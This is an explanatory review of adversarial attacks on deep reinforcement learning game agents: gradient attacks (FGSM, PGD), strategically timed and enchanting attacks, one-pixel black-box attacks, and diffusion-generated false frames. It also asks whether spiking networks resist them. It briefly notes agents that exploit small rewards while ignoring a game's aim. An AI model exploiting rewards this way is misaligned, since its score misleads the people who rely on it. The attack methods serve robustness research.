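# Noisy, hidden and adversarial inputs in deep reinforcement learning, and whether spiking networks help

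## Game-playing networks, damaged inputs and spiking neurons

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network receives an observation, its output determines an action, the environment returns a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that later actions earn more. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. When the observation is a video image, the policy depends on thousands of pixel values, and small or partial changes to them can make it lose most of its score. Several research groups have reported that policies lose less of their score under such changes when they run as spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, roughly as nerve cells do. The strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers changed in the image, which networks they compared and how they measured the drop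 in score.

### From screen to action

Most of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software platform that Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling proposed in 2013, runs dozens of these games in an emulator. The program playing the game, called an agent, receives screen images, sends back one of at most 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in the game score as its reward. An episode lasts from the start of a game to its natural end, often the loss of the last life, and its score is the plain sum of the rewards. This score is a natural but rough measure of how well an agent plays. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that an agent can sometimes raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would take to be the aim.

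The original platform is also deterministic: every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues exploited this with a crude search program, the Brute, which stores the histories of play it has tried and follows the best one so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for a deep Q-network. They then added "sticky actions", where at each time step the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while the deep Q-network's fell only to 3,123. So a high score on a deterministic game is weak evidence that a policy responds to the screen. This also matters for tests with damaged images, because a program that replayed a memorised list of actions would score the same however damaged the images were.

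Most of the robustness studies try to disturb a policy called the deep Q-network (DQN). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The raw frame is a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels. Preprocessing turns it grey, shrinks it to 110 × 84 and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The input is a stack of the last four squares, which contains 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224, numbers. A single frame shows only where a ball is, but the stack also shows which way it is moving. Two layers of convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) process the stack, followed by a layer of 256 units. All three layers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A final layer has one output for each legal action.

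Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward that follows if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For a network with weights θ, the algorithm shrinks the squared difference between the two sides,

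$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^{-})-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\theta^{-}$ an older copy of the weights. The examples come at random from a memory of recent play (a million frames in the original work), which breaks up the strong correlation between neighbouring frames.

During play, one pass through the network gives the Q-values for all actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, $a^*=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. It repeats that action for a few frames before choosing again. Mnih and colleagues used four frames in most games but three in Space Invaders, because the lasers blink and were invisible to the network with four.

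The agent's action depends only on how the network's outputs rank. A disturbance therefore affects play at a given moment only if it overcomes the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in that state. The training loss does not directly reward a wide gap.

DQN is no longer the strongest algorithm for Atari games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions a 2020 paper that reported success in 57 games with a meta-controller on top of the learning algorithm. The robustness studies still mostly use DQN or closely related algorithms.

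An agent that always takes the top-ranked action plays greedily. A 0.05-epsilon-greedy agent does so with probability 0.95 and otherwise picks an action at random; Mnih and colleagues evaluated their networks this way, and later studies often follow them. The choice affects what an average score means. Patel, Hazan and colleagues (2019), in *Improved robustness of reinforcement learning policies upon conversion to spiking neuronal network*, ran 100 greedy games of Breakout with a small ReLU network on black-and-white input. The mean was 6.0 and the standard deviation zero. From the same start the network plays the same game every time, and 100 episodes hold no more information than one. With 5% random actions the mean was 5.77 and the standard deviation 3.07. The random actions are not simply a handicap, either: Machado and colleagues note that epsilon-greedy policies tend to outscore greedy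 ones on this platform. (Papers write both the exploration rate and the attacker's budget as ε. The two are unrelated, and from here on the symbol stands for the budget.)

### Noise, missing input and computed perturbations

Damaging an agent's observation does not change the game itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this formally. In state $s$, the agent acts on an altered observation $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state depends on the true state $s$ and the agent's action. A bar drawn over a ball in the image, for example, does not stop the ball. The damage does harm only through the agent's actions, but this harm can build up because one wrong move leads to positions the agent would otherwise have avoided.

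Random noise changes pixel values without regard to the network, for instance by shifting each pixel by an independent random amount. Occlusion removes information, as when a blank bar covers part of the screen or a frame goes missing. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed from the network itself, or from a stand-in for it, to make the network choose a different action.

Occlusion may limit what any policy could achieve. The usual model is the partially observable decision process, which Wu, Wang and colleagues describe in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In this model, each true state produces observations with certain probabilities, and the agent has to act on a belief about the true state. If a bar hides the ball in all four stacked frames, no policy can read the ball's position from the input, and the best policy can only bet on likely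 positions. A perturbation of one grey level per pixel leaves the ball in plain view, so a better policy could in principle ignore the change. Zhang and colleagues add that the partially observable model does not cover an adversary, because fixed observation probabilities cannot represent a worst-case choice.

Random and computed changes of equal size also differ greatly in effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why, using a linear function of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If each input changes by $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up and the output shifts by $\varepsilon mn$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the output typically shifts by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a DQN, whose input has $n = 28{,}224$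 values, that is 168 times less. A trained network is not a linear function, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ReLU networks and similar networks behave linearly enough for the argument to apply.

They also tested whether training on random noise protects a network against adversarial attacks. They used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and changed pixels by up to a quarter of the full range. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size did about as badly, misclassifying 86.2% and 90.4%. A larger network trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9%. An experiment on random noise therefore cannot replace one on adversarial attacks.

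### The budget and the two standard attacks

An attacker who could change every pixel without limit could defeat any agent, so tests set a limit on the changes, called a budget. The usual budget, ε, limits the change to any single pixel, so the altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 on Atari, which is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some attacks instead limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (an $\ell_1$ budget), which allows large changes to a few pixels.

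Tests also have to specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has no such access. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tests black-box attacks in which the attacker trains a separate policy on the same game, computes perturbations against that policy, and applies them to the target in the hope that they transfer. In one version, the attacker knows the target's training algorithm and lacks only the random starting weights. In a harder version, the attacker does not know the algorithm either.

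The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who devised it for image classifiers. It takes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A classifier has a correct label from which to compute a loss. A policy has none, so Huang and colleagues assume that the policy plays well and treat its preferred action on the unaltered image, $a^*$, as the correct one. One obstacle is left. A DQN's chosen action does not change at all under tiny pixel changes, which makes the gradient zero for almost every input. They therefore turn the Q-values into positive weights that sum to one (a softmax) and attack those:

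$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}},\qquad J(x)=-\log p(a^*\mid x),\qquad x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

The softmax serves only to compute the perturbation. The agent still plays by taking the highest Q-value.

With only two actions, the action gap is $g(x)=Q(x,a^*)-Q(x,b)$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$. The loss rises as $g$ falls, so FGSM moves each pixel in whatever direction narrows the gap. To a first approximation, the gap shrinks by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x g\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, and the action flips if this exceeds $g$. A policy can therefore resist the attack because its gaps are wide or because they respond little to the pixels. The size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether a policy resists, since doubling every Q-value doubles both the gap and its gradient.

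Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the move in smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{k})\big)\Big).$$

The operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. The experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) start the search from random points within this limit, since a search from one point can get stuck. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed, not to find the best perturbation. Repeated small steps give the attacker better results. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

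Both methods push the network away from its preferred action without considering the effect on the game, so the replacement may be nearly as good. They also depend on informative gradients. If the gradients mislead the attacker, a problem called gradient masking, a network can look robust even though harmful perturbations exist. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability.

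### How to score robustness

The most direct measure is the score under perturbation, which is the agent's average score when it plays from damaged images. It estimates how many points the agent would score under those conditions, but it mixes skill with robustness. An excellent player may lose half its points and still outscore a mediocre player that loses none.

To separate the two, some papers report a decay rate, the share of the clean score that the perturbation takes away:

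$$D=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{perturbed score}}{\text{clean score}}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spiking Q-learning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares spiking and standard networks this way. The formula treats zero points as the bottom of the scale, but in many games it is not. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, agents A and B play a game in which random button-pressing earns 20 points, and agents C and D play one in which it earns −21, the lowest possible score. The last column divides the loss by the agent's margin over random play.

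| Agent | Random play | Clean score | Perturbed score | Decay rate | Share of margin over random play lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 400 | 210 | 47.5% | 50% |
| B | 20 | 24 | 21 | 12.5% | 75% |
| C | −21 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 37% |
| D | −21 | −20 | −21 | −5% | 100% |

B had barely learned the game, and the perturbation removed three quarters of what it had learned, yet its decay rate makes it look far more robust than A. C's 75% decay depends on which score the game counts as zero. D loses everything it had learned, but the formula returns a negative decay, which would normally mean an improvement. Chen and colleagues leave the decay rate blank for the standard network on Pong and for both networks on Tennis, where the clean scores are negative.

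The same problem arises in actual games. Mnih and colleagues report that random play scores 179 points in Space Invaders and their DQN scores 581, so a DQN reduced to random play would have a decay rate of 69%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.2 points and the DQN 168, so the same drop to random play would give a decay rate of 99%. Decay rates are therefore hard to average across games, and within one game they favour whichever agent starts closer to chance.

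A third measure is the share of states in which the perturbation changes the chosen action. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the action certification rate, which is the share of actions that provably stay the same under every perturbation within the budget, including those no attacker has yet found. Neither figure converts easily into points. In Pong, most moves matter little while the ball is far away, but one wrong move as it arrives loses a point. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of value, based on the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. For a DQN that change is either 0 or 1, because the chosen action either changes or stays the same. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most one point, a single state in which the action can change raises the bound to 19,802 discounted points, although no policy could collect more than 100.

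### Units that spike

A ReLU computes its output from its input in a single step, whereas a spiking unit has an internal state, the membrane voltage, that changes over a series of simulation steps $t=1,\dots,T$. The emulator does not advance during these internal steps, so the stack of frames stays the same.

At each step the unit charges, fires if the charge is high enough, and resets. Let $X_t$ be the weighted sum of its inputs. An integrate-and-fire (IF) unit adds up what it receives:

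$$H_t=V_{t-1}+X_t.$$

A leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) unit loses part of its charge at every step. In the form that Chen and colleagues use,

$$H_t=V_{t-1}+\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(X_t-(V_{t-1}-V_{\text{reset}})\Big),$$

where the time constant τ sets how slowly the charge drains. Firing and reset follow the same rule in both:

$$S_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_t\ge V_{\text{th}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad V_t=H_t(1-S_t)+V_{\text{reset}}S_t.$$

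The next layer receives only the pulse $S_t$, so a change in a unit's input can have no effect on the next layer or an abrupt one. With a threshold of 1, a reset to 0 and a constant input of 0.3, the IF unit's voltage rises through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2, and the unit fires at every fourth step. With the same input, the voltage of the LIF unit with τ = 2 approaches 0.3, and the unit never fires. The LIF unit fires at every third step when the input is 1.2 or 1.3, and at every second step when it is 1.4.

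A network of such units can express a Q-value as a firing rate, the number of pulses divided by $T$. Over $T$ steps the rate can take only $T+1$ values. Eight steps give nine levels, and two actions whose Q-values fall on the same level are indistinguishable. Greater precision therefore requires more steps, and Patel and colleagues ran 500 for every input. The reset also loses precision. The IF unit in the example fires at a rate of 0.25 for an input of 0.3 because each reset discards the 0.2 above the threshold. A subtractive reset keeps that surplus, so the unit fires three times in ten steps. Chen and colleagues avoid firing rates at the output. Their last layer consists of LIF units with an infinite threshold, which never fire, and each unit's highest voltage within eight steps serves as the Q-value.

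One of two ways to obtain a spiking policy is to convert a standard network that has already learned the game. Its weights are copied into a spiking network of the same shape, whose firing rates approximate the ReLU outputs. If the weights are copied unchanged, the deeper layers tend to stop firing, because a ReLU responds to any input above zero, while a spiking unit fires only when its charge exceeds a threshold. Patel and colleagues therefore multiply each layer's weights by a scaling factor. They found these factors harder to choose for Q-networks than for image classifiers, because the Q-values of different actions are close together and the differences are easily lost in the spike counts.

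Direct training builds the spiking network from the start by gradient descent. The difficulty lies in the firing rule: as a function of voltage the pulse is a step, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. A surrogate gradient is a smooth stand-in for that derivative. Chen and colleagues take it from the arctangent function,

$$\sigma'(u)=\frac{1}{1+(\pi u)^2},\qquad u=H_t-V_{\text{th}}.$$

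The network still sends all-or-nothing pulses forward, and the algorithm uses $\sigma'$ only in the backward pass, to adjust the weights. The stand-in equals 1 at the threshold and about 0.09 one unit away, so learning concentrates on neurons that were close to firing. An attacker running FGSM or PGD on a spiking network also needs a stand-in, because the gradient must pass back through the same step function to reach the pixels.

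Patel and colleagues expected spikes to help because biological neurons work well under harsh conditions despite being noisy. They also reasoned that small disturbances would not spread to neighbouring units, because a spiking unit does not pass on input that stays below its threshold. They went on to hide strips of the Breakout screen from a converted network.

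## Small computed changes to Atari frames

Hiding a strip of the screen removes information, but standard policies also fail when all the information is still in the image. Huang and colleagues were among the first to show this, in 2017. They attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders that they had trained with DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO and A3C train a network to output a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. TRPO limits how far a single update may change those probabilities. A3C collects experience from many copies of the game at once and also learns to estimate the value of the current state.

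### Three algorithms under attack

All the policies had the architecture Mnih and colleagues designed for DQN in 2013, so architecture cannot explain differences in the results. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of those that came close to the best score. Only one policy qualified for Seaquest with A3C. Each reported score is an average over ten games.

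The attacker perturbed every frame with FGSM, under one of three limits. If $\eta$ is the perturbation and $d=28{,}224$ the number of input values, the limits are

$$\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt d,\qquad \|\eta\|_1\le\varepsilon d.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ limit is the usual cap on the change to each pixel. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, each value changes in proportion to its gradient. The $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change, so the attacker ranks the values by the size of their gradients and pushes the top ones to black or white until the total reaches the cap. With ε at 0.001, the cap is 28.2, which is enough to turn 28 of the roughly 28,000 values from black to white.

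The paper reports its scores only as curves. In many cases, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. That is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding would remove the change in an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker with this budget must therefore change the numbers after preprocessing, just before they enter the network. Someone who could only alter the image file or the screen would need a larger budget.

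For the same ε, the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage. Against a DQN playing Pong, the best $\ell_1$ perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. The ranking of the attacks follows partly from how the limits are set. Any change that satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ limit also satisfies the other two, so the $\ell_1$ attacker can make every change the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can, as well as others. To a first approximation, the $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts the action gap by $\varepsilon d$ times the average gradient size, and the $\ell_1$ attack shifts it by $\varepsilon d$ times the gradient size at the most sensitive pixels. The two would do equal damage if all pixels mattered equally, so the size of the $\ell_1$ attack's advantage suggests that a few pixels matter far more than the rest, although changes this large go beyond what the linear approximation can describe.

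DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This may be due to how the policies chose actions rather than what the networks learned. The DQN policies played greedily, so any perturbation that changed the top-ranked action also changed the move. TRPO and A3C policies sample actions from their probabilities, so lowering the best action's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the move only about once in fifty decisions. Running the TRPO and A3C policies greedily would have separated the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

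They also tested whether perturbations transfer between policies, which was in some doubt because two policies for the same game may learn quite different features. Each policy gathers its own training data, and even the random starting weights affect which states it sees. Perturbations computed on another policy from the same algorithm did less damage than those computed on the target itself, and those from a different algorithm did less again, but scores still dropped considerably in most games, particularly at larger budgets. For most combinations of game and algorithm, the $\ell_1$ attack was almost as effective after transfer, probably because any policy that has learned Pong will respond to a second ball. Transfer is an obvious risk for spiking policies made by conversion, because an attacker who has the original standard network has the same weights.

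### How a tiny change flips an action

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how such small changes can matter, and an example with invented numbers shows the scale. Suppose that a DQN has an action gap of 0.05 in some state, and that the gradient of the gap has size 0.001 for each of the 28,224 input values, with a mixture of signs. FGSM with a budget of 1/255 moves every value in the direction that narrows the gap. The contributions add up to

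$$28{,}224\times0.001\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx0.11,$$

which is more than twice the gap, so the agent takes a different action. Now let each value move by the same amount but with a random sign. Most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{28{,}224}\times0.001\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx0.0007.$$

This is about one seventy-sixth of the gap, and the action stays the same.

In this example, an attacker can close the action gap with a budget of 0.0018, or 0.45 of a grey level. Random-sign noise would have to change every value by about 76 grey levels before its typical shift matched the gap, and even then it would flip the action in only about one state in six. The linear approximation would have broken down long before the noise reached that size. So a policy can look very steady under noise and still have an action gap that an attacker can close with an invisible change.

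A flipped action can lose the current point and may also leave the agent in an unfamiliar position. A DQN trains on its own recent play, so its Q-values fit best in the states that its own moves, including some random exploratory ones, tend to produce. After a series of forced errors, the paddle may be in the wrong corner with the ball heading away from it. If such positions were rare in training, their Q-values are largely extrapolated, and the network may rank the actions badly even on an unaltered frame.

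Image classifiers don't have this problem, because a wrong label on one picture does not change the next picture. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this difference as compounding along trajectories, and adds that a very aggressive attack during training can make the task unsolvable, so the agent stops learning. Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, so their scores do not separate the loss caused by unfamiliar states from the loss caused by new errors. An experiment that stopped the attack after a few wrong moves and measured whether the agent recovered would come closer to separating them.

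### Random noise and FGSM on Pong

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared computed perturbations with random noise on a single task, Pong, played by an A3C agent from frames of 42 × 42 pixels. The noise added a random amount between 0 and a maximum β to each pixel. The agent played almost as well as before with β up to 0.02, but much worse with β at 0.05 or more. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, and they ran their further attacks with ε at 0.001.

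By the linear argument, the attacker should have a smaller advantage here than on the larger DQN input. A frame has 1,764 values, so aligned changes should be about 42 times as effective as random ones, compared with 168 times for the DQN input's 28,224 values. The budgets of 0.05 and 0.001 differ by a factor of 50, which is close to 42, but the tests cover too few levels for this agreement to be strong evidence.

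Another problem is that the random amounts are never negative, so they brighten the whole image by β/2 on average. Unlike changes with random signs, this shared change does not cancel out across pixels. It shifts the action gap by β/2 times the signed sum of the gradients, which may be large. The damage at 0.05 may therefore come from the brightening rather than the graininess. Noise centred on zero would have been a cleaner comparison and might have shown an even wider difference between random and computed changes.

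Kos and Song then continued training the agent on frames perturbed with either random noise or FGSM. Both made it more resistant to FGSM when the perturbations were strong enough, and an agent trained on FGSM perturbations of one size also withstood larger and smaller ones. The benefit from noise seems to conflict with the MNIST results of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose networks gained almost nothing from training on noise. The Pong result may be specific to a weak attack, and Kos and Song warn that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed against the retrained agent.

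They also mapped the agent's choices around one frame. One axis follows the FGSM perturbation, the other follows a random direction at right angles to it, and each point shows the action the policy chose most often in seven samples. The map was a patchwork in which small steps led to different actions. Retraining did not smooth it and seemed to break it up further. This is only one frame, but the map does not support the idea that the retrained agent had learned wider, simpler regions for each action.

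### Choosing the moment

Kos and Song tried three schedules for perturbing frames, all with the same budget of 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. In Pong, the agent could apparently correct most isolated errors during the nine clean frames between perturbations, which suggests that errors do not always compound.

In the second schedule, the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The sensitive directions in the image must therefore change slowly, at least over ten frames of Pong, which gives an attacker time to compute each perturbation.

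For the third schedule, they used the value function that A3C learns, which estimates the total reward still to come. They perturbed a frame only when the estimate for the unaltered frame was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent is then close to scoring. This guided attack perturbed about 120 frames per game on average, against 125 for the blind attack on every tenth frame, and was much more effective.

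Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a similar idea, the strategically timed attack. Their measure of how much a moment matters is the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s)=\max_a p(a\mid s)-\min_a p(a\mid s),$$

where a softmax supplies the probabilities for a DQN. The attacker strikes only when $c(s)$ reaches a chosen threshold. In one game of Pong, a perturbation just before the ball arrived changed the agent's action from up to down, and the agent missed. A perturbation while the ball was far from the paddle did not affect the reward.

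This measure differs from the action gap, which compares the best action with the second best and determines how easily an attacker can change the action. $c(s)$ indicates how much the agent expects to lose from the worst possible change. The two can be very different. Pong has six legal actions, but Kos and Song found that they have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. If two actions both move the paddle up, their Q-values should be almost equal. The action gap is then close to zero and an attacker can easily swap the two actions, but the paddle still moves up. The share of changed actions alone therefore exaggerates the harm in a game like this.

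Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents on five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They used an optimisation method, slower than FGSM, that searches for a perturbation that makes the agent choose its least preferred action. No pixel changed by more than 0.007, or just under two grey levels. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

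DQN was again more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games. The exception was Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. The two groups used different attacks and trained their own agents, and either difference might explain the reversal. Any comparison of a spiking policy with a standard one needs similar caution, because a ranking from one attack on one game may not hold under a different attack.

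Lin and colleagues' second tactic, the enchanting attack, tries to steer the agent to a particular state instead of lowering its score. A video prediction model estimates what the screen will show after a given sequence of actions. A planner samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target and repeats the search around those. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state. In three of the five games, the attack reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It was less reliable in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. The targets came from random action sequences, not the agent's own play, so the attack can evidently take an agent to states it did not choose.

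### One pixel, six frames

The attacks described so far changed many pixels or used a network's gradients. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) changed only a few pixels and used no gradients. The targets were fully trained policies from a public collection for six games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q*bert and Beam Rider). They had been trained with DQN and with three algorithms that output action probabilities (PPO, A2C and ACKTR). The attacker can submit any image to the policy and see the resulting action probabilities, but cannot see the weights. This black-box attack gives the attacker more access than an attack through a substitute network, because the attacker can try every perturbation on the target itself.

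The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the following quantity positive:

$$\tilde D=\max_{j\ne o}\,p(a_j\mid s+\delta)-p(a_o\mid s+\delta).$$

Here $a_o$ is the policy's most probable action on the unaltered image. $\tilde D$ is the action gap with its sign reversed, measured in probabilities, so it is positive when another action has become more probable than $a_o$.

A genetic algorithm searches for the changes. Each candidate lists the positions and new brightness values of one to ten pixels. The algorithm starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best two, and creates the rest by recombining and randomly altering candidates. It stops as soon as $\tilde D$ is positive, or after 400 queries. The only limit on brightness is that each pixel must stay between black and white, so the changes can be large, but they affect at most ten pixels.

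Qu and colleagues choose which frames to attack by computing the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The entropy is low when one action has most of the probability and high when all actions are about equally likely. The attacker changes a frame only when the entropy is below a threshold. In Pong, the entropy is low when the ball is near the paddle, so this rule selects much the same moments as Lin and colleagues' rule.

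On Breakout, all four policies lost more than half their score when the attacker changed one pixel in each selected frame. One pixel is 0.014% of an 84 × 84 frame, which the paper rounds to 0.01%. With a stricter threshold, the attacker changed one pixel in an average of only six frames per game, about 1% of the average 535, and the DQN's score fell from 224 to 13.7. The PPO policy also lost much of its score, with 27 attacked frames. On Q*bert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN's score from 10,000 to zero, and in most games changing four pixels was enough to ruin almost any policy.

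One pixel could not flip the action in the invented example above. With a gradient of 0.001 everywhere, turning one input value from black to white shifts the gap by 0.001, a fiftieth of what the attacker needs. For a single value to close a gap of 0.05, the network has to respond to it at least fifty times as strongly. The result of Qu and colleagues is therefore direct evidence that these policies are much more sensitive to some parts of the image than to others. This is hardly surprising in Breakout, where the ball covers only a few pixels at this resolution and a policy that ignored small bright spots could not play. Because the network has to be sensitive to the kind of change the attacker makes, a defence that filtered out small details might also filter out the ball.

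The sensitivity is just as uneven over time. A game of Breakout has five lives, so six attacked frames are little more than one per life. Most of the damage probably came directly from missed balls at critical moments, rather than from a slow drift into unfamiliar states. A perturbation spread evenly over the game, as random noise is, would fall mostly on frames where the next move hardly matters. The score may therefore drop only modestly in a noise test even if the policy is fragile at critical moments.

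However, the same entropy threshold is not equivalent across algorithms, because the spread of DQN's softmax probabilities depends on the scale of the rewards. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN policies seemed more stable than the others as the threshold rose, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the attacker striking fewer frames at a given threshold. They also found a counterexample to Lin and colleagues' suggestion that stronger players may be more robust. In Space Invaders, the A2C policy had a higher clean score than the DQN policy but lost points faster as the number of altered pixels grew.

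The genetic algorithm found successful perturbations much sooner when it started from the one that had worked on the previous attacked frame. Sometimes the old perturbation worked without any further search. This agrees with what Kos and Song saw when they reused perturbations on Pong. The shorter search makes an attack during live play more practical.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

These early experiments used few policies, and two of their findings have not held up well: that DQN is especially vulnerable, and that a well-timed attack on some frames works as well as an attack on all of them. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated several of the older attacks on Breakout under an $\ell_2$ limit in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. Each cell of the table gives the average score under a white-box attack, then the score when the attacker had to compute the perturbation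 on a substitute policy.

| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 / 118.3 | 35.5 / 120.4 | 34.6 / 128.2 | 40.6 / 130.3 |
| Value-guided frames (Kos and Song) | 31.5 / 88.5 | 32.5 / 90.3 | 38.8 / 92.3 | 38.4 / 95.4 |
| Strategically timed (Lin and colleagues) | 57.7 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 68.2 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 44.4 / 69.2 |
| Learned sequence of perturbations | 6.6 / 28.3 | 8.2 / 20.4 | 6.0 / 22.2 | 6.9 / 20.2 |

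White-box FGSM cut the scores of all four policies by 90% to 92%. With the substitute policy, it cut them by 67% to 70%, and DQN lost the smallest share. These results cover only one game and use a different norm from the 2017 result in which DQN stood out as fragile, so they do not refute it. But they leave little reason to treat DQN as uniquely fragile.

Agents scored higher under the timed attack than under FGSM in the white-box setting, but lower in the black-box setting. The original version of the timed attack also computes perturbations differently from FGSM and aims at the least preferred action, so the black-box result may not be due to timing.

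The last row is the attack that He and colleagues propose. They train a transformer, a network that processes sequences, on records of earlier attacks. It takes in the recent frames, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation, aiming to lower the total reward and not just change the next action. The DQN scored 6.6 points under this attack and 34.3 under FGSM. Random play in Breakout scores about 1.2. Testing with attacks that pick each perturbation in isolation can therefore underestimate the damage an attacker who plans ahead could do. Most robustness tests, including those on spiking policies, use this simpler kind of attack.

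The number of inputs also matters, as the linear argument implies. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked DQN and other agents in two tasks without images. The agent sees 8 numbers in LunarLander and 25 in a highway driving task. They averaged the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the unattacked return, so 1 means no loss. Under FGSM, the DQN scored 0.79 in LunarLander and 0.97 on the highway. Aligned changes are only about 2.8 times as effective as random-sign changes of the same size with 8 inputs, and five times as effective with 25. The mild losses are consistent with the small number of inputs, although the tasks differ from Atari in many other ways, and a budget of 0.05 means something different for a lander's velocity than for a pixel.

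In Mohan and colleagues' results, PGD did less harm to the LunarLander DQN than FGSM, leaving 0.85 of the return, though a repeated attack should normally be stronger. They take this as a sign that a single step already crosses the sensitive decision regions. Their step size may also contribute. They used ten steps of ε/10, so an input moves by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. With larger steps, PGD might have done more harm than FGSM.

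In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that recent defences do well because attacks with a per-pixel limit barely change what an image shows. In their driving example, a PGD perturbation of 15/255 covers the picture in visible noise, but the pedestrians stay where they are, and a defence that removes the noise recovers the scene. Their attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, to produce a realistic false frame that fits the frames before it, such as one showing the crossing without the pedestrians. The attack cut the reward by more than half in several environments, against every defence they tried.

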